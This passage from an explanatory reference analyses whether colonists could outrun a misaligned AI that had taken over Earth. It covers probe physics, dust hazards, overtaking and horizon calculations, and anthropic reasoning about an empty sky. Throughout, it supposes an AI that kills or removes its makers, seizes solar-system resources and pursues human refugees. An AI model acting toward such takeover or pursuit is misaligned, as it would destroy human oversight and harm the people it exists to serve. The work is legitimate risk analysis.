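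Gros assumes that about half of this mass is the sail and the rest is tethers and cargo. That compares well with a fusion rocket, and a replicator of roughly the 500 tons Freitas assumed might ride in front of the sail, attached by the tethers. A 30-gram replicator gains nothing from a sail. For a 1.5-ton craft, Gros has to cut the speed to 1/300 of c, so the trip to Trappist-1, 39.5 light-years away, takes 12,000 years. *Combining Magnetic and Electric Sails for Interstellar Deceleration* (2016) proposes adding a second kind of sail that repels the same particles with an electric field.

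A probe sent to smash into a colony would not need brakes, but it would have to hit a small target from light-years away. It would also have to steer itself for most of the trip, because signals from home would take too long to arrive. Eubanks, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Science from the In Situ Exploration of the Proxima Centauri System*, propose flying a swarm of tiny craft past a planet at 0.2c. They calculate that astronomers would have to measure the planet's orbit at least a hundred times more precisely to aim within about 100,000 km.

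### Dust

Space near the Sun holds roughly one atom per cubic centimeter and far fewer grains of dust, but even a tiny grain is dangerous at high speed. A 2.5-microgram grain, a tenth of a millimeter across, would hit a probe moving at 0.5c with the energy of about 8 kg of TNT. At 0.01c, it would hit with about the energy of a heavy machine-gun bullet.

Sandberg's dust limit is the speed at which one grain carries enough energy to break every chemical bond in the probe:

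γ = 1 + km/(Mc²)

Here m is the mass of the probe, M is the mass of the grain, and k is the energy that holds a kilogram of the probe together, about 66 megajoules for diamond. The Lorentz factor, γ, measures how close something's speed is to the speed of light, c. It is 1 at rest, 2 at 0.87c and 3 at 0.94c.

For the 2.5-microgram grain, which Sandberg considers a plausible hazard, the formula limits a 30-gram probe to 0.13c and a 5-kg probe to 0.91c, and it hardly limits a 35-ton probe at all. Lighter probes take less energy to launch, but they are easier to destroy. The real limits could be higher or lower, because an impact would destroy part of the probe rather than spread evenly through it.

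Grains that size may not be common enough to matter. In the usual models of interstellar dust, almost all the mass is in grains far smaller than a thousandth of a millimeter. Sandberg says that if these models are right, the dust limit is irrelevant next to the problem of braking, but that newer observations suggest there are more large grains than the models predict.

The same uncertainty affects the most detailed study of a fast probe. In *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium*, Hoang, Lazarian and colleagues (2016) calculated the damage to a gram-scale craft flying at 0.2c to Alpha Centauri, the star system that includes Proxima. Dust would wear away about half a millimeter of its front surface, and heavy atoms in the gas would damage quartz to a depth of about a tenth of a millimeter. Graphite would hold up much better. A single grain 0.015 millimeters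 across could destroy the craft, but they put the chance of hitting one at practically zero. That estimate depends on a dust model with almost no grains that large, and they call the grain sizes along the route very uncertain.

Nobody has tested dust impacts at these speeds. Bailer-Jones, citing simulations by Hoang and colleagues, suggests that about a centimeter of graphite or quartz would protect a craft from all but the largest grains, though much of the shield would be gone by the end of the flight. *Radiation conditions in relativistic interstellar flight* (2020), however, finds no theory describing the impact of such grains on solid matter, and says a thin shield might not be enough. Its suggestions include a layer of ice that the ship would keep freezing over its nose during the flight.

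An AI could also accept losses and send spare probes. The number it must send for one to arrive grows exponentially with the distance, the probe's frontal area and the density of dangerous grains. Sandberg points out that in nearly all cases, either a few spares are enough or no reasonable number is. Armstrong and Sandberg estimated that 40 probes per galaxy would be enough at 0.99c, and two at 0.8c or below, for journeys mostly through the much emptier space between galaxies. For the short flight to Proxima, Eubanks and colleagues plan to launch 1,000 sails and expect 300 to survive all kinds of loss. The sails would fly edge-on so that less dust hits them.

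### Heat and radiation from gas

The gas between the stars hits a probe moving close to the speed of light as a beam of high-energy protons. Sandberg calculates that at 0.86c this beam delivers 46,000 watts to each square meter of the probe's front, about 34 times the strength of sunlight at Earth. At 0.94c it delivers 150,000 watts.

A probe's temperature depends on its shape, because the front absorbs energy and the whole surface radiates it away. By Sandberg's formula, a cube 1 meter on a side would settle at about 330°C at 0.86c, too hot for ordinary electronics. At the same speed, a rod 1 meter long and 1 square centimeter in cross-section would stay below freezing. Sandberg's cube would not reach the melting point of iron until about 0.997c, and the rod would stay below that temperature even closer to c.

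Heat is therefore less of a problem than the damage protons do inside the probe, where they break bonds and set off showers of other particles. Sandberg thinks a thick shield could in principle protect against this damage at moderate values of γ. At 0.2c, by contrast, Hoang and colleagues calculate that the front of the craft would be at about −15°C in gas of one atom per cubic centimeter.

### Why heavy probes fly slower

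The best-studied way to reach a tenth of light speed is to push a thin reflective sail with a laser, which avoids carrying fuel. The laser has to work quickly because its beam spreads as the sail moves away. Bailer-Jones shows that a 1-megawatt laser, as powerful as any that can run for long, would need nearly 500 days to give a 10-gram sail enough energy to reach 0.085c. Long before that, the beam would be hundreds of kilometers across, and nearly all the light would miss a sail a few meters wide. Finishing the push in minutes takes about 100 gigawatts and a set of telescopes equivalent to a mirror roughly a kilometer across.

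A heavier sail accelerates more slowly and gets less of the push it needs before it loses the beam. Eubanks and colleagues say that, for a given laser, the final speed falls with the fourth root of the mass, so a craft 16 times heavier goes half as fast.

| Mass of the craft | Speed from the same laser |
|---|---|
| 3.6 grams | 0.2c |
| 100 grams | 0.087c |
| 1 kg | 0.049c |
| 100 kg | 0.015c |

Extending the same rule to a 500-ton replicator gives a speed of only about 0.002c, or 550 km per second, which would still get it to Neptune in about three months. A bigger laser would raise every speed in the table, and an AI with a Dyson swarm would have plenty of power for one.

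A probe light enough for the laser to push to 0.2c, however, cannot carry a magnetic sail or a useful rocket to slow down, so it flies past its target in a few hours. A probe heavy enough to brake travels much more slowly unless the laser is enormous. Armstrong and Sandberg propose a 15-ton or 35-ton probe that is almost entirely braking fuel, which is why they need such a powerful launcher.

Human progress on laser sails has been modest. Breakthrough Starshot, which the billionaire Yuri Milner announced in 2016, aimed to send gram-scale craft to Alpha Centauri at 0.2c. Scientific American's *How a Billionaire's Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart* reported that the project is on hold and that most of the promised $100 million never appeared. Researchers had combined the beams of tens of lasers in a laboratory and assembled pieces of sail a few millimeters across. Starshot needed a 100-gigawatt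 array and a 4-meter-wide sail of about one gram that could survive an acceleration of 40,000 times Earth's gravity. *Starshot Is a Success* (Benford, 2026) objects that the first phase was only meant to look for insurmountable obstacles and possible solutions, and that it did so. *Photonic Lightsails* (2025), a review of sail designs, lists stability and cooling among the unsolved problems.

### Travel times, and what each speed would require

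At 0.01c, a probe covers 3,000 km every second, so it crosses the distance from Earth to the Sun, about 150 million km, in just under 14 hours. Mars is between about half and two and a half times that far from Earth, so the trip takes 7 to 35 hours. Saturn takes about six days to reach.

These times leave out speeding up and slowing down, which matter on short trips. At a steady acceleration equal to Earth's gravity, a probe would take three and a half days to reach 0.01c, by which time it would be well past Mars. It could reach Mars at its closest in about two days without going that fast, by accelerating at that rate for half the journey and braking for the other half.

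The table below, worked out for this reference, also ignores acceleration and braking.

| Speed | Earth–Sun distance | Neptune | Proxima Centauri | What it would take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 km/s | 100 days | 8 years | 77,000 years | Voyager 1 already does this |
| 0.001c | 6 days | 6 months | 4,250 years | Better solar sails, or a nuclear rocket |
| 0.01c | 14 hours | 17 days | 425 years | A fusion rocket or a very large laser |
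| 0.1c | 83 minutes | 42 hours | 42 years | The same, plus proven dust shields |
| 0.5c | 17 minutes | 8 hours | 8.5 years | A giant launcher and near-perfect fission brakes, or better |
| 0.99c | 8 minutes | 4 hours | 4.3 years | Kilograms of antimatter, or a target that needs no braking |

Only the first row is based on machines that exist. The others are consistent with known physics, but they need technology that nobody has demonstrated, and each row needs more of it than the row above.

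A probe with Daedalus's exhaust speed could stop from 0.01c by burning about a quarter of its mass, and ordinary armor looks sufficient against dust at that speed. The remaining obstacle is the engine, which fusion research is still a long way from producing. Bailer-Jones notes that the best laser-fusion experiments have released about 10,000 times less energy per pellet than Daedalus needed, and that the US National Ignition Facility fired only one or two pellets a day when it first got more energy out than the laser put in.

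At 0.1c, the dust shield and brakes also have to work, and nobody can fully test either without flying something that fast. At 0.5c and above, the probe also depends on a replicator weighing only about 30 grams, or on a launcher that can launch a much heavier replicator. The 0.99c probe would need about 1.5 kg of antimatter, and humanity has made only a tiny fraction of a gram so far.

Bailer-Jones thinks it may be many decades before people can send even an uncrewed craft to the nearest stars, and nobody knows how much sooner a superintelligence could do it. This uncertainty matters very little to colonists on Mars, because an AI using present rockets could reach them in about seven months once the planets were in the right positions. Reaching people around Saturn or Neptune could take anywhere from days to about a decade, and reaching a colony at Proxima Centauri could take from under ten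 years to tens of thousands of years.

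## Whether a colony that left first could stay ahead

Colonists who set out for another star before an AI took over Earth would have a head start equal to the time between their departure and the AI's first launch after it. The AI's probes would almost certainly fly faster, because a ship full of people would be far heavier. How much the head start helps depends on how far the colonists are going, how much slower they are, and whether there is anywhere the probes cannot follow.

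### The overtaking rule

Suppose a colony ship leaves for a star at distance L and travels at speed v₁. After a head start of d years, the AI launches a probe at a higher speed, v₂. The ship arrives L/v₁ years after it left. On the same clock, the probe arrives after d + L/v₂ years. The probe therefore gets there first if:

L/v₁ > d + L/v₂

The rule ignores speeding up and slowing down, which matter little over light-years.

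A ship traveling at 0.01c needs 425 years to reach Proxima Centauri, 4.25 light-years away. Suppose the AI launches a probe at 0.5c after 200 years, when the ship is 2 light-years out. The probe passes the ship four years later and reaches Proxima 208.5 years after the ship left Earth, more than 216 years before the colonists. Armstrong and Sandberg allowed 31 years for dismantling Mercury, so a self-copying probe might have used up most of the new system by the time the colonists arrive. Even a probe traveling at 0.02c, launched on the same day as the faster one, would arrive 12 years before the ship.

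To reach Proxima first, these colonists would need a head start of more than 416 years. But arriving first would not save them, because the probe would still be on its way. With a head start of 500 years, they would land after 425 years and the probe would arrive about 83 years later. Choosing a more distant star would shorten their time there by 98 years for each extra light-year, because the ship would take 100 years to cover that distance at 0.01c and the probe only two.

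Setting the two arrival times equal gives the distance at which the probe catches up:

L = d × v₁ × v₂ / (v₂ − v₁)

The next table, worked out for this reference, applies this to a head start of 1,000 years and a probe at 0.5c.

| Speed of the colonists | Where the probe catches up | Years since the colonists left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01c | 10 light-years | 1,020 |
| 0.05c | 56 light-years | 1,110 |
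| 0.1c | 125 light-years | 1,250 |
| 0.4c | 2,000 light-years | 5,000 |
| 0.49c | 24,500 light-years | 50,000 |

The probe would catch the colonists sooner if they stopped to settle stars along the way than if they flew nonstop. Their speed matters a great deal when they are nearly as fast as the probe, but hardly at all when they are much slower. A ship at 0.1c goes 10 times as fast as a ship at 0.01c, but the probe would catch it only 230 years later than the slower ship.

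### When to leave

The overtaking rule grew out of a problem about explorers with no enemies, the "wait calculation" of Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel – The Wait Calculation and the Incentive Trap of Progress*. If ships keep getting faster, a crew that leaves today can expect a later ship to overtake it. Everyone then has a reason to wait, and perhaps nobody goes. Kennedy found that there is nevertheless a best time to leave. If speeds double every h years and the trip would take τ₀ years with today's engines, a crew that waits t years before leaving arrives after a total of:

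t + τ₀ / 2^(t/h)

At first, waiting leads to an earlier arrival, because each year of delay cuts many years off the flight. This stops being true when the flight time has fallen to about 1.44 × h, where h is the time it takes for the flight time to halve. From then on, another year of waiting saves less than a year of travel.

The outcome depends heavily on how fast travel speeds grow. Kennedy assumed growth of 1.4% a year and found that the earliest possible arrival at Barnard's Star, six light-years away, would be 712 years after 2006. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, compared the speeds of an 1804 steam locomotive and Voyager 1 and estimated growth of 4.72% a year, a doubling every 15 years. At that rate, reaching Barnard's Star would take a little over 200 years in total, about 22 of them in flight. Heller warns that small changes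 in the growth rate have dramatic effects. His estimate is also questionable because Voyager 1 left Earth in 1977 and nothing has left the solar system faster since.

Heller mentions a 1944 short story by A. E. van Vogt in which a crew spends 500 years flying to Alpha Centauri and finds that people who left later have already settled it. Colonists fleeing an AI could be overtaken by the AI instead, which would be much worse. Unlike explorers, they would also have to leave before a deadline, the AI's takeover. By Heller's trend, the best time to leave for the nearest star is around 2190, at about 0.2c. If an AI took over Earth in 2100, everyone waiting for that date would still be at home. Those who left just before the takeover would be traveling at about 0.003c and would need nearly 1,500 years to arrive.

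Kennedy notes in the abstract that growth rates can change, in which case leaving earlier may turn out better than waiting. Sandberg adds that if rival groups all wait until technology stops improving, the group with the most resources wins the race, so a weaker group may do better to leave early and quietly. An AI that had just taken over a planet would face much less pressure to leave early. It could keep improving its probes for as long as the overtaking rule held, which would be centuries against the ship at 0.01c.

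### Gathering resources first

The AI could also use the time to collect more energy, as in Sandberg's near-far strategy. In his example, two groups race to a destination 200 light-years away. The richer group has 80% of a solar system's resources, uses them all to launch immediately, and arrives in 240 years at 0.83c. The poorer group could reach only 0.55c if it launched directly, and would take 361 years. Instead, it first sends probes to nearby stars, takes over the resources there, and uses them to launch for the distant target. It arrives after 214 years, 14 more than light would need.

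This works because the volume of space that the poorer group can reach grows with the cube of the time it spends gathering, and launch speed depends on how much energy it has for each kilogram of probe. If D is the distance and t the time spent gathering, Sandberg's formula for the total time is:

T = t + (D/c) × (1 + kt³) / √(kt³ × (kt³ + 2))

Here k measures how fast the new resources accumulate relative to the mass of the probes. With Sandberg's density of 0.004 solar systems' worth of resources per cubic light-year, the best gathering time is about 12 years. By then the group's first probes have swept a sphere almost 7 light-years in radius and collected about 24 times its original resources, and the group can launch at more than 0.98c. If it gathers for less than 7 years, it will be too slow to catch the richer group, and if it gathers for more than 40, it will leave too late.

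The result depends on using the new resources almost immediately. Sandberg concedes that the strategy may fail if this takes long, and notes that his earlier paper with Armstrong put the time at about 40 years. Adding that to the 214 years gives 254 years, so the poorer group would lose this race. With the same numbers, it would win only if the destination were more than about 275 light-years away.

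The poorer group wins only because the richer one makes what Sandberg calls "a major strategic mistake" by dashing early for the distant star. The richer group could have sent faster probes to the same nearby stars, claimed them, and then launched for the distant one. In a race between colonists and an AI that controls the solar system, the AI is the richer group. If each side can see what the other is doing, the AI can always copy the colonists' plan at a higher speed. The nearby stars where the colonists would have to gather resources are also the first ones the AI would reach. So the near-far strategy mainly helps the pursuer. An AI that took over long after the colonists had gone could spend decades gathering resources and lose very little.

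In Sandberg's races, whoever arrives first keeps the prize, because a defender could destroy its resources rather than surrender them, leaving an invader with nothing. Sandberg notes that this reasoning fails if the invader wants something other than resources. The threat of destroying resources would therefore not protect colonists from an AI that came to remove a possible rival.

### Beyond the reachability horizon

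Even a faster pursuer could never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance, because the expansion of space is accelerating and light that leaves Earth today will never get there. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2017) puts this reachability horizon at about 16.7 billion light-years, measured by how far away the galaxies are now. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) gets 16.5 billion from slightly different measurements of the expansion. The horizon moves about one light-year closer for every year a traveler delays.

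Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, treats the 16.6 billion light-years calculated there as a travel budget, which makes the escape condition easy to derive. Call the budget R. A craft that keeps up a constant speed v₁ eventually covers v₁/c as much distance as light, so fugitives leaving today can reach anything closer than (v₁/c) × R. A probe that leaves d years later has a smaller budget, R − cd, and can reach anything closer than (v₂/c) × (R − cd). The fugitives can settle beyond the probe's reach if their limit is farther out than the probe's:

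v₁ × R > v₂ × (R − cd)

Rearranging this gives the largest speed disadvantage they can afford:

(v₂ − v₁)/v₂ < cd/R

For a head start of 1,000 years, cd is 1,000 light-years, or about 6 parts in 100 million of 16.7 billion light-years. If the probe flies at 0.5c, the fugitives can be at most 9 meters per second slower and still stay ahead. A head start of a million years would allow a difference of 9 kilometers per second. Fugitives who were 10% slower than the probe would need to leave about 1.7 billion years before it.

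If the fugitives and the probes travel at the same speed, any head start is enough to reach a refuge, though a small and very distant one. Ord estimates that about three galaxies a year become unreachable even at the speed of light. Travelers at 0.5c lose access to about one every two or three years, so a 1,000-year head start would leave roughly 400 galaxies that the fugitives could reach and the probes could not, all now about 8 billion light-years from Earth. By Ord's figures, the fugitives would arrive there roughly 300 billion years after the Big Bang, when the universe is more than 20 times its present age. The probes would eventually catch any settlement founded before then. An early settlement would have about 1,000 years before the probes arrived, and later ones would have longer, because the expansion of space widens the gap between the two fleets. By the time the universe was 150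 billion years old, the probes would be about 2.8 million years behind.

The calculation assumes that both sides keep up a constant speed relative to the galaxies they pass. But the expansion of space gradually slows any craft that coasts, so a traveler has to keep its engines running or stop to refuel and accelerate again. Sandberg reports that a probe launched at 0.5c and left to coast would get about 4 billion light-years from home, while one that stopped every billion years to regain its speed would get 7.5 billion. Fugitives who coasted from 0.5c would end up no farther away than a pursuer that kept up a steady 0.26c. To stay ahead, they would have to stop and regain speed, and their stops could not be much longer than those of the probes chasing them.

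Escape also requires leaving the Local Group, which is the Milky Way, Andromeda and about 50 smaller galaxies. Gravity holds them together, so the expansion of the universe will never separate them, and a colony anywhere in the group would stay within the AI's reach forever. A ship slower than about 0.002c cannot leave the Milky Way. A colony in a neighboring galaxy outside the group would be safe only after about 150 billion years, when Ord expects the Local Group to lose contact with everything outside it, and the AI would have until then to make the trip.

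The horizon may not exist. Ord's figures assume that dark energy, whatever is accelerating the universe's expansion, keeps a constant density. If it weakened enough for the acceleration to stop, a traveler could eventually reach any galaxy, and a faster pursuer would eventually catch the colonists wherever they went. Ord wrote in 2021 that measurements fit a constant density but could not yet rule out the alternatives.

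An AI's motives could also bring the effective horizon nearer. Olson (2022) calculates that probes travelling at 0.5c can never send a signal home if they settle more than two-thirds of the way to the farthest distance they can reach, so an AI that cared only about its home region would gain nothing by sending probes that far.

### Outrunning light

In principle, a ship that never stopped accelerating could also escape pursuit, even if space were not expanding. *Timing relationships and resulting communications challenges in relativistic travel* (2023) considers a ship that accelerates forever at one g, the acceleration of gravity at Earth's surface. Light sent toward the ship more than 0.97 years after departure never catches up, so no probe launched that late could either. The ship always moves slower than light but gets so close to light speed that the gap never closes.

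Passengers might survive the trip, because time on board would pass slowly. Heyl (2013), in *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel*, calculates that a ship accelerating at one g could cover 99% of the greatest possible distance in about a century of the crew's time, including a stop at the end. The calculation is sound, but it leaves out fuel and dust. To reach its peak speed, a perfect rocket that turned all its fuel into light would need nearly 30 billion tons of fuel for every ton of ship. Stopping would require the same ratio again, with the stopping fuel counted as part of the ship's mass while it accelerated. The dust and gas described in the previous section would destroy the ship long before it reached that speed. If the engine stopped early, the light, and any probe fast enough, would begin to gain on the ship again.

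### Which fugitives could escape

In *Outrunning the law* (2015), Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh asked how groups in space would behave if one wanted to control or punish another. They think the weaker group would probably flee at a large fraction of the speed of light, or both groups would expand as fast as possible to claim resources. They conclude that escape would be relatively easy for "any reasonably-sized space-faring group".

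The conclusion follows from their assumptions, though it seems hard to reconcile with a margin of 9 meters per second. They assume that future humans can copy natural processes, including some mental ones, and have factories that can expand to use any resources they find. Groups with the same technology would probably face the same physical speed limits. Sandberg makes this point about rival probes, which gain nothing from extra resources once both sides have reached the limit. If fugitives and pursuers are equally fast, the fugitives can stay ahead by leaving first.

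Armstrong and colleagues also describe how a powerful group could prevent escape by expanding in every direction before anyone tried to flee, and occupying the places where fugitives would have to stop. They suggest that the long-term shape of human society in space may depend on who expands first. An AI that took over Earth would have every advantage in such an expansion except a head start, so fugitives would need to be well on their way, and at full speed, before the takeover.

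A ship carrying living people would struggle to reach that speed. Armstrong and Sandberg note that a spaceship with human couples, life support and a factory would count as a self-replicating probe, but it would weigh thousands of tons, accelerate slowly and have many social problems. In an example made for this reference, getting a 10,000-ton ship to 0.01c takes about as much energy as the world now uses in a month, even with no losses. Getting it to 0.5c takes more than 200 years' worth.

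A colony ship would be lighter if it carried people as data. Olson wrote in a 2022 paper that an expanding civilization need not send bodies between galaxies, because it could send the data for rebuilding bodies or minds at the destination. Estimates of the information in a human brain run to hundreds of terabytes, so at the storage density of DNA the records of a thousand people might weigh about a gram. The ship could then be as small and fast as the AI's own probes. But it would also need machines that could build a settlement from raw rock, grow or reconstruct people, and run everything unsupervised for centuries before anyone woke up.

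A society without advanced AI seems able to build the slower kind of ship. If Heller's trend continues, humanity would reach 0.01c around 2127, though with small craft. Marc Millis, a former NASA researcher, estimated in 2010 that a ship for about 500 people could be ready by around 2200, but it might be too slow to reach another star (Centauri Dreams, *interstellar flight in the news*, 2012). His estimate depends on economic growth and political will as much as on engineering.

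Launching a heavy ship at half the speed of light would take something like the space industry that an AI would build, and a light ship would need to carry an automated builder able to make its own decisions. A society might conceivably build either ship with specialized automation and no superintelligence, but nobody has shown how. Otherwise, only people who had already built advanced AI and kept control of it could escape for good, and they would have much less need to leave.

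People without such technology would have only the slow ships, which give them little extra time if the AI pursues them immediately. At 0.01c, colonists with a 1,000-year head start would be caught 1,020 years after leaving, only 20 years later than if they had stayed near the Sun and the AI had reached them on the day it set out. But they would be much farther away, which could matter if the AI did not know where they had gone or did not consider them worth pursuing.

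## What the empty sky says about expanding AIs

Astronomy offers a partial check on whether misaligned AIs spread at close to the speed of light. The universe is 13.8 billion years old, and other technological civilizations may have arisen long before ours. If they often built such AIs, we might expect to see one, or for one to have reached us already.

No expanding AI is known to have reached Earth or taken over another galaxy. This is stronger evidence against such AIs in our own galaxy than in others. Ivliev notes that even at 0.01c a probe would cross the Milky Way's disk in about 10 million years, less than 0.1% of the galaxy's age. Michael Hart in 1975 and Frank Tipler in 1980 therefore took the absence of aliens from Earth as evidence that none capable of such expansion had arisen nearby. In other galaxies, astronomers can look for heat, because an AI that captured most of a galaxy's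 starlight would have to give the energy off again as infrared radiation. Ivliev cites a 2015 search of data from NASA's WISE satellite that found no obvious case of a galaxy dominated by such a civilization.

### Olson's model of expanding civilizations

*Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (Olson 2015) models a universe containing a few expansionist civilizations. They appear at random places, at a rate that follows the number of Earth-like planets old enough for intelligence to have evolved. Each sends self-copying probes in every direction, and the region it controls grows as a sphere at a constant speed v until it meets another sphere. The spheres grow like bubbles in boiling water, and Olson adapts the equations that cosmologists use for similar bubbles in the early universe.

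Olson's model applies even if nearly all civilizations prefer to stay at home, because a single self-copying probe is enough to start an expansion, and the few that expand would end up with nearly all the resources. Some expansions might start by accident. In Olson's example, somebody switches on a self-improving AI with a crude goal such as "maximize performance" and too few safeguards, and the AI finds no reason to stop at the edge of its planet, solar system or galaxy.

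### Why fast expanders are hard to see

Light from an expansion that begins D light-years away takes D years to reach us, and probes traveling at a fraction v of light speed take D/v years. The warning time is the difference, D × (1/v − 1). At 90% of light speed, the probes have covered 90% of the distance when the first light arrives.

Speed also determines how many expanders we could see. In Olson's model, the volume an expander fills is v³ times the volume its light fills. So of all the expanders whose light has had time to reach us, a share v³ would already be here, and only the remaining 1 − v³ would be visible but still on the way. The next table, calculated for this reference, shows both effects. The warning times ignore the expansion of space.

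| Speed of expansion | Warning, if it starts a billion light-years away | Share already here | Share visible but not yet here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 9 billion years | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 0.5c | 1 billion years | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 0.9c | 111 million years | 73% | 27% |
| 0.99c | 10 million years | 97% | 3% |

The actual warning could be shorter, because Olson assumes that the thin front of probes would be invisible from a distance and that only the large-scale engineering that follows some time later could be seen. If the machines took more than about 10 million years to make a visible change at home, the probes in the last row would get here before we could see any sign of them.

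Suppose that on average three expanders should have started within the region whose light has reached us. If they travel at 0.5c, there is a 69% chance that none of them has reached Earth and a 7% chance that we see none of the others. At 0.99c, the chances are 5% and 91%. The chance of both outcomes together is the product of the two, which is about 5% at any speed. An unconquered Earth and an empty sky are therefore evidence that expanders are rare, but they don't by themselves show how fast expanders travel.

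However, nobody is left to look at the sky from a place that an expander has overrun. Robin Hanson and colleagues used this selection effect in their 2021 "grabby aliens" model to explain why we find ourselves living before any frontier has arrived. If we set aside the fact that Earth is unconquered, because we could not have observed anything else, only the chance of seeing no expanders from an unconquered Earth counts. Someone could then believe that misaligned AIs are fairly common and spread at 0.99c, and not be surprised to see nothing. But they would also have to believe that we live in the 5% of space that the AIs have not reached. With 100 expanders instead of three, that share would be about 1 part in 10^42. People disagree about whether being so lucky should count as evidence against a theory.

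### What Olson and Ord inferred

Anthropic reasoning deals with evidence that depends on someone being there to observe it. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (Olson and Ord, 2021) combines Olson's model with one school of anthropic reasoning, the Self-Indication Assumption, which holds that you should reason as if you had been picked at random from all the observers who might have existed. Under this assumption, a theory becomes more likely in proportion to the number of observers in your situation that it predicts.

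Their calculation has three unknowns:

- n, which sets how common civilizations at our stage are. Here it is the average number that would have arisen in the region whose light has reached us.
- p, the chance that such a civilization goes on to expand between galaxies. Olson and Ord call this q, which already stands for the takeover chance here.
- v, the highest practical speed of expansion, which they assume is the same for everyone.

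They leave readers to supply their own initial beliefs about p and v. Nobody knows how often civilizations arise, so for n they give equal weight to every power of ten from 10^−100 to 10^10 per billion years in each cube of space a billion light-years wide. They say even this range may be too narrow.

The number of civilizations that find themselves in our position, in a part of space that nobody has overrun, is proportional to:

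n × e^(−n × p × v³)

The first factor gives more weight to a crowded universe. The second is the share of space still free, which shrinks as expanders fill it. Adding up over all values of n, with equal weight for each power of ten, gives 1/(p × v³). Olson and Ord therefore divide the reader's initial probability for each value of p by p, and for each value of v by v³, then rescale so that the totals come to 100%.

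The effect on estimates of speed is large. They imagine someone evenly split between a top speed of 0.1c and one of 0.9c. Slow expanders leave room for several hundred times as many civilizations like ours, so this person should become 99.9% confident in the slower speed. The effect on estimates of p, the chance of expanding, is smaller. By the same rule, someone evenly split between 10% and 90% should become 90% confident in the lower figure.

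Olson and Ord read the lower p as bad news for human survival. A civilization might fail to expand for harmless reasons, such as giving up dangerous technology, but they show that these reasons cannot explain the whole drop in p. If p is the product of several independent chances, such as surviving long enough to build the probes and then choosing to launch them, the same rule lowers each of them. Katja Grace reached a similar conclusion in 2010 with a different model, in which the Milky Way is full of civilizations at our stage and a later obstacle stops them from spreading.

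If a misaligned AI destroyed its makers and then spread between galaxies, Olson's model would count that as an expansion and include it in p. The update therefore makes this outcome less likely, and favors disasters that leave behind nothing able to travel. A colony gives good protection against that kind of disaster. But a civilization saved by its colonies could go on to expand, so the update is also evidence against relying on colonies, either because they tend to fail too or because civilizations seldom found them in time.

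### What a search that finds nothing changes

Olson and Ord then asked how these estimates should change if astronomers searched for expanding civilizations and found none. The answer depends on f, the fraction of visible expanders that the search would have detected. Instead of dividing the initial probability of each speed by v³, they now divide it by:

v³ + f × (1 − v³)

If f is zero, the search was useless and nothing changes. If f is 1, the divisor is 1 at every speed, and the reader goes back to what they believed about speed before any anthropic argument. This is because slow expanders were likely only because they allowed a crowded universe, and a universe crowded with slow expanders should be full of visible ones. The table applies the formula to the person who heard the two lectures.

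| Fraction of visible expanders the search would detect | Confidence in 0.1c over 0.9c after finding none |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% |
| 1% | 98.5% |
| 10% | 88% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 100% | 50% |

Astronomers have seen no expanding civilizations, so the next step would be to estimate f for existing data. Olson and Ord leave its value open, and their prediction about speed depends heavily on it. An expander might be easy to miss, since nobody knows what its galaxies would look like.

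Searching for expanding civilizations doesn't change the estimate of p, the chance that a civilization expands. A search limits how many expanders there could be, but the same number could come from many civilizations that each had a small chance of expanding or from a few that each had a large one, and the first is still more likely under the Self-Indication Assumption. Only humanity's own successful launch would restore the original estimate, and Olson and Ord point out that this would come too late to guide anyone.

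Olson and Ord propose a test. If the Self-Indication Assumption is right, interstellar engineering should prove unexpectedly difficult, and the 0.2c that Breakthrough Starshot was aiming for may be close to the limit for anyone, at least over very long distances. Starshot's troubles are only weak evidence for this, because it was also short of money. Olson and Ord say that if much higher speeds come to look practical, both the speed prediction and their gloomy estimate of human survival would lose their support. That would be a relief, but also alarming, because an AI could use the same engines.

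The result depends on the Self-Indication Assumption, which many people reject. Olson and Ord acknowledge reasons for skepticism about it, as about every other school of anthropic reasoning. The result also depends on the reader's prior beliefs, and someone already certain that expansion is either extremely slow or extremely rare would not update at all.

### Whether AI itself explains the silence

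Garrett's proposal that AI destroys civilizations before they settle other planets would explain why we see no aliens, but not why we see no AIs. In 2017 Olson argued that even if advanced aliens tended to be "monks who have forsaken all worldly gain", their accidents with superintelligence could be among the largest observable phenomena in the universe. His argument relies on the claim that almost any superintelligence would seek more resources, whatever its goal. If that is right, a universe in which AI regularly killed its makers would show more visible activity than one in which civilizations died in ordinary wars.

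One possible explanation for the empty sky is that the AI perishes too, as it would in the nuclear war that Garrett imagines, or if it killed its makers while it still needed them to run the power stations and chip plants. Ivliev places the difficult step at roughly this point, before a civilization has an AI-run industry that can maintain itself and expand beyond its home planet. On this view, few civilizations stay stable long enough to get there. For colonists, this is the most hopeful explanation, but it requires AIs to be powerful enough to end a civilization and yet almost always too dependent on it to survive alone. That is plausible for a catastrophe caused by weak systems, but much less so for a superintelligence that could choose when to act.

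Another possibility is that the AI survives but has no wish to leave. The astrophysicist Sergey Popov made a version of this argument in the Russian science newspaper *Troitsky Variant* in May 2026. As Ivliev reports it, Popov expects civilizations to become too complicated for their members to manage, so they hand more and more large decisions to AI. He argues that people dream of spreading through the galaxy for prestige or romance, and that a rational AI would see no point in it.

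Ivliev agrees about the prestige but argues that rational behavior depends on the goal. An AI that valued its own survival, or its civilization's knowledge, would want copies elsewhere in case of a local disaster, and sending them would take little energy. A 10 kg probe moving at 0.01c carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of energy, which a large nuclear reactor produces in half a day. Launching one a year would cover every system within 100 light-years in about 10,000 years. Ivliev gives a similar answer to the idea that advanced minds turn inward and concentrate on computing at home. A mind in one place is vulnerable, and backups would use only a tiny fraction of its resources.

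Popov's argument is also about a different kind of AI from the one colonists would fear. His AI advises a civilization and talks it out of a romantic project. A misaligned AI that had removed its makers would not have inherited their romanticism, and if it expanded, it would do so for material, energy or safety. Popov's reasoning, as Ivliev presents it, does not show that those motives are irrational.

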